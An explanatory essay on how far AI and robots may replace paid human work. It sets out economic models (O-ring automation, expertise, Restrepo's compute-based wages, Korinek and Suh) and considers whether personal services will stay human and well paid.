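# AI and the replacement of human labour: how far it may go, and whether personal services will remain

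## The claim, its parts and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things which used to require human thought, such as writing, planning, recognising images and, when it controls a robot, handling objects. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much paid work it will take over. One view is that AI and robots will eventually do nearly everything people now do for a living, leaving mostly work in which the customer wants a human being, such as looking after children and old people, teaching, therapy and hospitality.

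The argument in its strongest form is that machines keep getting better and cheaper, while people need food and housing whatever they earn. Once a machine can do a piece of work for less than a person can live on, competition pushes employers to use it. Machine-made goods become cheap, so people have money to spare. They spend it on the attention of other people, which a machine cannot supply however good it becomes, and jobs become concentrated in personal services. Pay there stays low because many people can enter this kind of work and those who have lost other jobs crowd into it. A middle class that lived on office salaries and skilled trades then needs another source of income, most obviously the state.

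That chain contains five claims:

1. Machines will be able to do most of the tasks that people now do for pay.
2. Employers will use machines in place of people for those tasks.
3. Spending and jobs will move to personal services.
4. Those jobs will pay too little to sustain a middle class.
5. The state will have to support incomes.

Any part of the claim can be false while other parts are true. A machine may be able to do a job but go unused because it costs too much. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, gives the example of robots that fold laundry more productively than people but cost more than a human cleaner. Employers may automate on a vast scale, and customers may then spend the savings on new machine-made products instead of on services from other people. Personal services may employ most workers and pay them well. Governments may have to support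 incomes even without a shift to personal services, because people who lose their jobs find no other work.

### Tasks, jobs and the labour share

Economists who study automation treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, which are units of work such as drafting a letter or lifting a patient. For example, the economist Alex Imas pointed out in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that doctors fill in insurance documents and phone pharmaceutical companies, and that talking to patients is not the main part of the job. Automation means that a machine does a task in place of a person, as when software completes the insurance form without human help. Augmentation means that a machine makes a person more productive, as when software lists the likely diagnoses and the doctor, who still decides, gets through more cases. The same program may do both. Displacement happens only when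 a doctor loses the job, or a young doctor never gets one, because a machine does the work.

Automating a task can even increase the number of people in an occupation. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now runs an investment firm, described such a case in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*. In the future clinic he imagines, AI diagnoses patients and proposes treatment, while a person delivers the news, listens and reassures. Patients want far more than the five minutes they get in many countries, so the clinic needs more staff, though perhaps with four years of training instead of ten. Lee expected health care to become much cheaper as a result. With more caregivers and less training, each would probably also be paid less, which matters for the fate of the middle class.

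In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) uses house painting to show how improving technology can first raise employment and later reduce it. With a brush one hair wide, painting a house takes thousands of person-years, so nobody hires painters. With a ten-centimetre brush, most homeowners can afford the job, and thousands of painters find work. Rollers and spray guns lower the price further, but employment falls slightly because most people who want a painted house already have one. When one person runs a hundred painting robots, hardly any painters are left. Russell drew this rise and fall as an illustrative curve, without data, and expects most industries to end up on its downward side.

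Another measure, besides jobs and pay, is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital and land. Patel puts it at about 60% and says it has stayed near that level for hundreds of years. Some economists believe it has fallen in recent decades, but Imas cites work in which the fall disappears under consistent accounting. The long stability is less reassuring than it looks, because an industry that needed no people anywhere along its supply chain would be new. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, observed in the same interview that nothing has yet been completely automated if one follows the supply chain back to the people who built the machines. By that measure, capital's share in American computer and electronic products is only around 50%.

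Jobs, wages and the labour share can move in different directions. For example, a town of 100 workers might produce £5 million of goods and services a year and pay £3 million of that in wages. The table compares three possible futures with this present, all in today's prices.

| | Output | People in work | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | £5m | 100 | £30,000 | 60% |
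| Output doubles, everyone keeps a job | £10m | 100 | £40,000 | 40% |
| Output doubles, half the town loses its jobs | £10m | 50 | £80,000 | 40% |
| Output rises slightly, people move to worse-paid work | £6m | 100 | £27,000 | 45% |

A labour share of 40% can occur with a pay rise for everybody or with mass unemployment. The town in the bottom row has full employment and a higher labour share than the two above it, but its workers are poorer than they are today. How income is spread among people also depends on who owns the machines. When output doubles, £6 million a year goes to owners. That could be £60,000 for each of the 100 workers, which is more than any of them earns today, or it could all go to one family.

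### Who has made the argument

The economist David Ricardo gave the worry about machines replacing labour its first careful statement in 1821, when he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had believed until then that labour-saving machines benefited everyone, because the capital that had employed workers in one trade would employ them in another. The new chapter retracted that view and used a numerical example to explain why. A capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages, and the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of that year he owns a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he can still take his £2,000 profit. But that leaves only £5,500 for the next year's wages, less than half of what he paid before.

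Ricardo then explained how employment could recover. Cheaper goods let the rich save more, and new savings employ more people. He also thought that workers had an interest in how the rich spend. A landlord who buys furniture creates only the work of making it, while one who keeps "menial servants" adds their jobs to the total. This is an early version of the idea that personal service will employ the people whom machines displace. Imas, talking to Patel, said that Ricardo was right about which jobs would go but wrong about the result, since employment among people of prime working age in 2026 was at its highest level apart from the peak of 2000. This is a fair criticism of Ricardo's pessimistic example but less fair to the chapter as a whole. He had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, and wrote that in practice machines arrive gradually and new savings would soon restore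 the demand for labour.

In a 1930 essay, John Maynard Keynes expected technology to leave people with leisure as their main problem. Russell discusses the essay and asks what follows if people turn out to need something useful to do. He considers it possible, perhaps likely, that within a few decades machines will do essentially all routine physical and mental labour more cheaply than people can. Wages would then fall below the poverty line for anyone unable to compete for the remaining skilled jobs. Most people would supply "interpersonal services", as therapists, tutors, companions and carers for children and the elderly. This forecast assumes that people go on working because work is good for them.

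Russell's view of pay is more hopeful than the strongest form of the argument. He argues that childcare has low pay and status partly because nobody really knows how to do it well, whereas orthopaedic surgeons earn a great deal because centuries of research have made their methods work. A comparable science of human minds and happiness could make personal services valuable and well paid, though building it would take decades. He says universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to every adult regardless of circumstances, looks like paradise to some people and an admission of failure to others, and he does not settle on either view.

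Lee's version is blunter, and his dates vary. In the IEEE Spectrum interview, which accompanied his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he said that about half the world's jobs were in danger, though it was debatable whether they would go in 15, 20 or 30 years. In *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*, he estimated that roughly half of all jobs would disappear within a decade. He expected the wealth from AI to raise consumer spending, including spending on social workers, therapists, teachers and life coaches, and he thought that some of the new social jobs would be highly paid. He argued that universal basic income would not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence will result in loss of jobs*, a commentary on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he proposed a "social investment stipend", a respectable government salary for people who devote their time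 to care work, community service or education. The state would then support incomes by paying for personal services directly. Lee was still giving similar career advice in August 2026. According to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), he said the most important of his four suggestions was to move toward human relationships.

*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) asks how institutions should adapt if machines drive wages down until labour becomes economically redundant. By 2026 that possibility had entered mainstream policy debate, which *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) sorts into three loose camps: the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The alarmed, who include Korinek and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly a decade,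 because employers will adopt it quickly and new jobs will not make up the loss. The patient, who include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the change to take several decades because AI is unreliable and organisations adapt slowly. The excited, who include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, expect AI to create more work than it removes, some of it in jobs that centre on human contact.

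The idea that personal services will be the main refuge for human labour combines the alarmed view of what machines will do with the excited view that richer customers will want more from other people. Its best-known recent statement is Imas's *What will be scarce?*, which uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy in which a human being's involvement is part of what the customer buys. Imas allows that labour's share of income may fall even while this sector remains a substantial part of the economy. He wrote the essay with a darker scenario in mind, of "ghost GDP" and spiralling deflation, which he takes very seriously, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*. Trammell's central prediction, which he gave to Patel, is that new machine-made products will keep absorbing spending, as they have since the Middle Ages,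 and that intrinsically human work will stay a negligible share of it. Even so, Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes an "emerging consensus" that relationships are what people will have left.

### Why work might stay human

A job can stay with people because machines cannot yet do it, because law or liability requires a person, or because customers want a person. All three reasons can apply in home care. Bathing a frail man takes dexterity that robots lack, some rules reserve nursing tasks for licensed staff, and the man may prefer human company. The growth of care employment today is therefore weak evidence of preference on its own, because it would look much the same if robots' lack of dexterity were the only obstacle.

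Technical limits on automation have often proved temporary. Economists used to hold that machines could do routine work, which people can spell out in rules, but not work that rests on judgement, with medical diagnosis as a standard example. Susskind explains that diagnostic systems then reached the accuracy of doctors without copying their judgement, in many cases by comparing a new image with a very large store of earlier ones. Physical work has been slower to automate. Lee told Beijing Daily that robots are not yet nearly as capable as AI models, so replacing people in physical work may take longer.

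Legislators can reserve a job for humans for as long as they choose. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Russell doubted that this would make much difference, since leaving a decision to the machine is often easier and cheaper. Many such rules rest on a moral belief, for instance that only a person should sentence another person. Susskind argues that this belief can survive better machines only if it does not depend on results. Anyone who wants human judges because they judge better will lose that reason once a machine outperforms them.

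Preference is the most likely of the three to last, because a better machine still doesn't give customers the person they want. Chess computers have beaten the best human players since 1997, and people still watch humans play. But customers prefer a person in fewer cases than professionals tend to assume. Shoppers accepted automated checkouts because they wanted to pay and leave, and had dealt with the friendly cashier only to do that. Susskind looks for lasting cases where people value the contact itself, as when a dying person wants someone to feel their suffering as well as understand it. Even there he expects people to weigh the human touch against what machines offer, and thinks that tastes may shift. People may also want a human without paying for one. Tuncdogan and Acar, who expect AI to replace every job eventually, suggest in Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job*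 that friends and family with AI-powered apps could provide the human touch for free.

The principle of comparative advantage implies that some work would remain for people even if none of these reasons held. A machine that is better at everything is still most useful where its lead over people is largest, which leaves other tasks to people. Similarly, the footballer Lionel Messi would do better to keep playing football than to switch to knitting, even if he were also the world's fastest knitter. But Susskind stresses that the principle does not guarantee that the remaining work would pay enough to live on.

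By the spring of 2026, AI could match professionals on many desk tasks. Tawil describes a test by the AI company OpenAI, built from work tasks that took an average of seven hours. Expert judges rated the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model as good as or better than the human answers 83% of the time. Top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI company, say they have almost entirely automated their coding.

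## Models in which machines take part of a job

Amodei had earlier been much more pessimistic about white-collar jobs, but in May 2026 he suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, and that part may grow to fill the working day. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans asks when this would happen. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend the time on strategy and serve clients better. But if the firm has no more legal work than before, it might need fewer lawyers.

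### The O-ring model

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the theory, a product needs many steps that must all go well, so the value of each step depends on the quality of the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a worker whose job consists of several tasks. Output is found by multiplying the qualities of all the tasks, so a complete failure in one makes the rest worthless. The worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time spent on it. If the firm rents a machine to do a task at a fixed quality, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks.

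Suppose a job has ten tasks and the worker spends one hour a day on each, at a quality of 1. Output is the product of the ten qualities, which is 1. Machines then take over nine tasks and do them exactly as well as the worker did. The worker spends all ten hours on the tenth task, its quality rises to 10, and so does output. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. The worker's pay can rise, because the value of the machines' work now depends on the one remaining task.

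A slightly worse machine does a surprising amount of damage. If the machines do each of the nine tasks 90% as well as the worker did, output is 3.9 instead of 10. At 77% the gain has gone, and at 70% output is 0.4, less than half of what the worker produced alone. In general, when machines take over k of n tasks, output rises only if

machine quality ÷ the worker's earlier quality > ((n − k) ÷ n)^((n − k) ÷ k)

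If a machine takes over only one of the ten tasks, it needs to be 39% as good at it as the worker, because the worker can spread the saved hour over the other nine.

These figures overstate what the worker's extra time adds, since ten hours on a task seldom make the result ten times as good as one hour would. If quality grew with the square root of time, perfect machines would raise output about threefold, and machines doing nine tasks would have to reach 88% of human quality to raise output at all.

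In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the gain from automating one task depends on how well the others are done, so a firm may automate nothing while machines steadily improve and then automate several tasks at once. They also conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another, because these scores usually only add up the tasks that AI could do.

In the model, the same worker does the remaining tasks, but a firm can also split the job. The economist Luis Garicano argues in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that the outcome depends on how cheaply a firm can separate one task from the rest. Booking flights was easy to separate from a travel agent's other work, and the United States now has over 60% fewer travel agents than at the peak around 2000. Those who stayed moved into luxury trips and charge planning fees. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies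 rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Customer service has proved harder to split. A leading company in Hangzhou has used its own AI model for two years and still needs human agents, because a routine call can turn delicate without warning. One of its managers said that switching back and forth between AI and people would cost too much.

### How much more customers buy

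A worker who becomes ten times as productive may still lose their job if demand for the product doesn't grow. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day, but customers still want only ten in total, the firm needs one worker.

The number of jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose AI cuts the price of a service and the labour needed for each unit to a tenth of their former levels. If the elasticity is ε, purchases are multiplied by 10^ε. Each purchase needs a tenth of the labour, so employment is multiplied by 10^(ε − 1).

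| Price elasticity | Purchases, compared with before | Employment, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no change |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

The calculation assumes that the elasticity stays the same as the price falls, that the quality of the service, customers' incomes and working hours do not change, and that the price falls in proportion to the labour used. The last assumption is often wrong. If wages are half the price, and rent and materials cost the same as before, cutting the labour per purchase to a tenth lowers the price only to 55% of its old level. At an elasticity of 1.5, purchases then rise to about two and a half times their old level and employment falls by three quarters. Keeping all the jobs would take an elasticity of nearly 4. A firm with few competitors might also keep part of the saving as profit, which would reduce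 employment further.

Elasticity can also change as the price falls, as in Russell's house-painting example once most houses are painted. Imas told Patel that economists do not know consumers' demand elasticities. Confident forecasts that cheap legal advice or software will create more jobs than it destroys are therefore partly guesses.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Two groups of American clerks had jobs full of routine work that computers could take over, and their fortunes went in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give these figures, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation:

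| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62m | 1.11m | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54m | 1.48m | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them the harder work of reconciling accounts and solving problems. It also took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left them with counting stock and filling shelves.

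In Autor and Thompson's model, people can do any task at or below their own level of expertise, and they must be able to do every task in their occupation that machines don't do. Only people who can do the hardest remaining task can therefore enter the occupation. When machines take over the simple tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones, fewer people qualify and pay rises, whereas automating the hard tasks lets more people qualify and lowers pay. If machines take over all the expert tasks, anybody can do what is left, and pay falls to the level of every other job that needs no expertise.

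To test this, Autor and Thompson compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 American occupations. They scored each task by its vocabulary, treating rare words confined to one field as a sign of specialised knowledge. *Beyond Job Displacement*, their plainer account of the same research, reports that pay rose by 18% when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, a measure of spread. Employment tended to fall as required expertise rose.

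The evidence on clerks fits the theory, but other causes may have contributed. Average pay for accounting clerks would also have risen if the worst-paid ones had left. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that demand for bookkeeping may have run out, a possibility their model excludes by assuming an elasticity above one. Online shopping probably created many of the new inventory jobs. But rising demand would normally raise pay, and inventory clerks' pay fell by 13%, so a larger pool of applicants is a good explanation for at least part of the change.

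Evidence since ChatGPT's release offers some early support for these models. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Advertisements fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI. Pay rose where AI could take over the routine parts of a job and fell where it could take over the specialised parts. *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) found no meaningful displacement on average in Germany between 2017 and 2023, but workers with deep knowledge of their field gained while others often lost.

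Many middle-class salaries depend on training that keeps other people out, so AI's effect on pay depends heavily on which part of the work it takes. Writing basic code is the most expert part of a junior software engineer's job but a chore for a senior engineer, so Autor and Thompson expect AI that does it to lower the junior's pay and raise the senior's. In medicine, they think AI diagnosis could reduce doctors' pay and let nurse practitioners earn more by taking on work that only doctors do now. Lee's imagined clinic, with its larger and less trained staff, is an example of AI opening work to more people.

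Some people would therefore rise into the middle class as others fell out of it, and more may fall than rise. The consultancy PwC's *Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), which draws on Klein Teeselink and Carey's method, estimates that AI makes the work less expert in about half of advertised jobs worldwide and more expert in about a quarter. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found that wages in American jobs with high exposure to AI fell by 4.9% relative to wages in jobs with low exposure, with no detectable change in employment. This is a correlation, but it resembles the town in which everybody still has a job and earns less. The accounting clerks who stayed in their occupation fared better, though it lost half a million jobs.

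### New tasks for people

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo study automation across the whole economy. When machines take tasks from people, demand for labour falls (the displacement effect). Cheaper production also makes the economy richer, which increases demand for the work people still do (the productivity effect). Innovation also creates new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

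Autor (2026) shows in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that, in a simple version of such a model, average pay equals the share of tasks people do multiplied by output per worker. If people do 60 of 100 equally valuable tasks and machines take over 15 of those 60, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Output per worker must then rise by a third to keep average pay the same. Machines that are barely cheaper than the people they replace won't raise output that much. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues similarly that automation can be good for workers, but only if the machines are vastly better than people.

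New tasks have been a major source of jobs in the past. Autor and Thompson estimate that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940. New work also tends to pay well because few people have the expertise for it, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*. But the people who lost the old work usually don't get the new work. Displaced factory workers, for example, rarely became programmers. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) criticises task models for assuming that displaced workers move smoothly into other jobs, though perhaps worse-paid ones.

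AI is already creating new tasks. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that these were widespread in exposed occupations in Denmark, but it rules out any effect larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch.

New tasks are less certain to keep going to people than the record since 1940 suggests. Older computers could do only work that people had already reduced to rules, so new tasks went to people. AI learns from examples, so it may master a new task before many people have made a career of it.

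### When people become the weak link

In the O-ring model, workers fare well as long as machines leave them at least one essential task. Imas points out that firms have the strongest reason to automate that last task. If a firm spends, say, $10 million to automate one of an employee's 20 tasks, it still needs the employee, but if it spends the same amount to automate the last one, it saves the entire salary. Exposure scores therefore understate the risk to jobs with few tasks. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, and long-haul drivers mostly just drive. Imas worries more about them than about management consultants, who have seven or eight different tasks that depend on one another.

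A reader of Imas's essay commented that office workers could become more and more valuable until suddenly they were not. In the ten-task example, the worker who concentrates on the last task does it at a quality of 10, so a machine with a quality of 1 would not replace them, although it matches what they could do before. A machine that reaches 8 produces almost as much without a salary, so the job may disappear even though the worker is more productive than ever.

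Better machines also make human mistakes matter more. Suppose machines do nine of ten tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, and a person does the tenth with a 95% chance. Replacing the person with a machine that succeeds 99% of the time raises the whole job's chance of success by only half a percentage point, because something else usually goes wrong. If the other machines are 99.9% reliable, the same replacement raises it by four points, from 94% to 98%. Human delays also matter more when machines are faster. If AI drafts a contract in a minute and a person takes a day to approve it, the firm can hardly get faster without removing the person.

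A 2023 experiment shows that a person who edits a machine's work may add little to it. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. Those with access took 17 minutes on average instead of 27 and got better grades. But their grades were no higher than those of ChatGPT's unedited text, even though about half of them said they had edited it. The tasks were short and generic, which suited ChatGPT, while many real jobs require knowledge of a particular company or customer. However, the software was also far weaker than today's.

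For a short time, a human and a computer working together played better chess than either alone, but then human help stopped improving the computer's play. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be following the same pattern, in which case Hangzhou's human agents are a temporary exception.

People may also get worse at the tasks they are supposed to check. Doctors at four Polish medical centres began using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the change and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Autor warns that the study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so something else may explain the drop.

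People can even lose tasks that they do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can give AI several consecutive steps. The cheapest arrangement may include middle steps that people do better. The paper's data fit this pattern: AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. The cost of switching between AI and people, which protected the agents in Hangzhou, can therefore lead a firm to give AI the remaining steps once it does most of the work.

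Garicano replies that organisations also need people to settle conflicts and take responsibility. When an electrician and a plumber both need the same wall on the same day, somebody with authority has to decide, and a firm can fire a manager who decides badly. Nobody can sue an AI agent, and there are no courts or professional registers to hold one accountable, though Garicano accepts that these could exist in principle. He expects this sort of work to employ more people than services in which customers want a human. That is doubtful if AI does the rest of the work, because one accountable manager could then sign off work that used to take a whole department.

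## Models in which machines can do every task

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) goes beyond the O-ring model by considering an economy in which AI can do everything people do for pay. He concludes that people would still earn wages, but wages would no longer rise in step with the economy, and almost all income would eventually go to the owners of computers.

### Two assumptions and two kinds of work

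Restrepo assumes that researchers develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute (the computing resources that run AI). He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, compute includes both computing and energy, with AI controlling the machinery. A firm that can automate a job won't necessarily do so, because the compute may be worth more elsewhere.

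Bottleneck work is work the economy needs in order to keep growing. Formally, if total output grows without limit, then either the amount of this work or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit. Restrepo's likely examples include producing food and energy, science, logistics and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without becoming ever more valuable. His examples of supplementary work include hospitality, arts and crafts, design, customer support and judging court cases. People would regret having less of these things but would not treat it as a crisis.

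Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose that only people repaired power lines. The number of people is limited, so each repair would become more valuable as the rest of the economy grew. At some point a repair would be worth more than the compute needed to do it by machine, and firms would start using machines. People might still repair lines, but the economy would no longer depend on them.

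### What a worker is worth

From then on, a worker is worth the compute that employing them saves. Restrepo measures this in compute-equivalent units (CEU), counted at whichever of the worker's possible tasks would take the most compute to reproduce. If all work is bottleneck work and all workers have the same skill, output is

Y = A × (Q + CEU × H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the number of workers and A is the output from one unit of compute. The wage is A × CEU. In many models of today's economy, machines and labour multiply each other, so better-equipped workers produce more. Here they are simply added together, so a new data centre raises output without making any worker more productive.

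With A and CEU both equal to 1, and 100 workers, the formula gives:

| Compute | Output | Wage | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

Output rises fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom, but every worker can buy only as much as before, and the whole gain goes to the owners of compute.

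The real economy is far from the bottom row. Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains therefore have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the computers. If AI needed as much compute as a brain to do a person's work, computing capacity would have to double 13 to 23 times to match that of all human brains, and about seven more times to reduce labour's share to 1%.

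Wages stay flat only if the model leaves out technical progress. In a second version, AI also does scientific research, and the resulting knowledge multiplies the output of both compute and labour. If compute grew tenfold and technology became twice as productive, wages would double while output rose up to twentyfold. Workers would get richer, although labour's share of output would still shrink towards zero.

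### Why comparative advantage does not keep machines out

In his conference slides, Restrepo considers the objection that some bottleneck work should always remain for people if they specialise in what machines are relatively worst at. He uses an example in which AI makes bread and people make wine.

In an invented example, a meal consists of one loaf of bread and one bottle of wine. Each of 100 people can make either a loaf or a bottle a day, while AI needs one unit of compute for a loaf and five for a bottle, so people have a comparative advantage in wine. If AI has 100 units of compute and makes only bread while people make only wine, they produce 100 loaves and 100 bottles, enough for 100 meals with none left over.

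With 700 units, the same division of labour would produce 700 loaves and still only 100 bottles, so most of the bread would go to waste. It's better to spend 200 units on bread and 500 on another 100 bottles, which makes 200 meals. With 5,500 units there are 1,000 meals, and AI makes 900 of the bottles.

People still make wine, because that work saves the most compute. A day's work saves five units and producing a meal takes six, so the daily wage is five sixths of a meal. The wage stays the same however much compute there is. Comparative advantage therefore determines which work people do and guarantees that the work is worth something, but it doesn't stop machines from doing the same work or make the wage grow.

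The wage depends on how good machines are at people's work compared with other work. If better software cut the compute needed for a bottle from five units to two, the wage would fall from 0.83 of a meal to 0.67. If it also cut the compute for bread by the same proportion, the wage would not change.

### Jobs that are not worth automating

Supplementary work may stay with people even if customers would be just as happy with a machine. Suppose it takes ten units of compute to replace a waiter, and those units could produce goods worth 10 elsewhere. If many people are willing to wait at tables, the wage might settle at 6, and restaurants would keep human waiters because they cost less than the machine. If the wage rose above 10, restaurants would start to automate.

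Restrepo thinks much of today's work could survive in this way, while compute goes to problems such as fusion energy or defence against asteroids. But as Fortune (2026) put it, "Surviving automation is not the same as sharing in growth". The cost of the machine limits the waiter's wage, however rich the customers become, unless they insist on being served by a human.

A future with many low-paid hospitality jobs would therefore not show that people had come to value human contact more. These jobs would also be less secure than jobs that exist because customers prefer a human. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling. If software improved until replacing the waiter took only five units of compute, and compute was still worth as much in other uses, the restaurant would automate the job.

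### When wages rise and when they fall

Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they would in an economy with no AI. They could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive economy they can't earn less outside it. In the bread and wine example, 100 people without machines make 50 meals, or half a meal each, which is less than the 0.83 each earns with machines.

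But today's economy already has a lot of automation. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, object that workers might lose when the economy moves from partial to full automation. In the same example, suppose AI has 700 units of compute and can make bread but not wine. Bread is then so plentiful that it is practically free, and each extra bottle of wine makes an extra meal possible, so a day's work earns a whole meal. Once AI can also make wine, the number of meals doubles but the wage falls from 1 meal a day to 0.83.

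*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads. In its basic model, production needs many different tasks, and if a machine can do a task, it does it as well as a person. The table applies the paper's formula to an economy with ten machines per worker, where tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5).

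| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| All | 11.0 | 1 | 9% |

At first, people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, and the abundance of machine work makes those tasks more valuable. Later, people crowd into the few remaining tasks. Wages reach their lowest point before machines can do everything. In this example, that happens when machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, because machines are then as scarce as people. In the bottom row, workers earn no less than they would without machines, as Restrepo proved they must, but far less than they did when machines could do 70% of the tasks.

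Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that more automation should still raise wages in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries, even as labour's share of income falls. They attribute 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. The estimate is reassuring about the next step in automation, but not about automating the last remaining tasks.

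The level to which wages would fall is harder to determine. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that Korinek and Suh's calculation of the final level is arbitrary. They start from a formula that fits today's economy and change one number until machines and people become perfect substitutes, while holding another number fixed. Holding a different number fixed would give a different wage, and Trammell reports that Korinek confirmed they had no particular reason for their choice.

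#### The case for rising wages

The opposite result, that new technology raises average wages, has a simple proof. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) recounts a version that Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, published in 1965. If it takes a units of labour and b units of capital to make one unit of goods, and competition keeps the price equal to the cost, then

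w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

where w is the wage and r is the interest rate. With a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and interest at 5%, the wage is 1.16. Now suppose a new machine halves the labour needed, to 0.25, and raises the capital needed to 0.5. If interest stays at 5%, the wage rises to 1.90. The savings have to go to somebody, and the owners of capital get only the usual rate of interest, so workers receive the rest. Wages would fall only if the demand for machines pushed the interest rate above 42%.

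Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, prove a more general version. Average wages rise if four conditions hold:

- doubling all inputs doubles output;
- markets are competitive;
- the interest rate stays the same;
- machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.

Some groups of workers may still lose. The proof also assumes that labour is the only input nobody can manufacture, and Caselli and Manning acknowledge that it would fail if robots were identical to people. In Simon's equation, a technique that needs no labour has a = 0, so the wage disappears from the equation.

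#### What matters under full automation

Trammell sorts the possibilities by how well machines replace people and by what happens to output when labour and capital both double. The table shows the effect on wages when machines can produce everything, capital becomes plentiful, and workers' productivity does not separately improve.

| When labour and capital double, output | Machines are close substitutes for people | Machines are perfect substitutes |
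|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | unclear | wages fall |
| doubles | wages rise | unclear |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

People often argue that nobody will pay a decent wage if a robot can do the same job for the price of a little electricity. Trammell replies that the electricity would become valuable because it could do so much. Cheap robots lower wages in one industry, where extra output drives down the price of the product, but not necessarily across the whole economy. That would require something people need for their work to become scarcer.

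Capital could be that something. Suppose some firms use only robots, while others employ people with tools. If robots become more productive, investors move money from tools to robots, and people have less to work with. In a simple version of Trammell's formula, where a third of the income from work with tools goes to capital, doubling the productivity of robot-only production lowers wages by 29%, unless technology also makes people with tools more productive. Caselli and Manning rule this out by assuming a constant interest rate. Robots that earn high profits would push the rate up, so a constant rate is one of the least safe assumptions to carry over to full automation.

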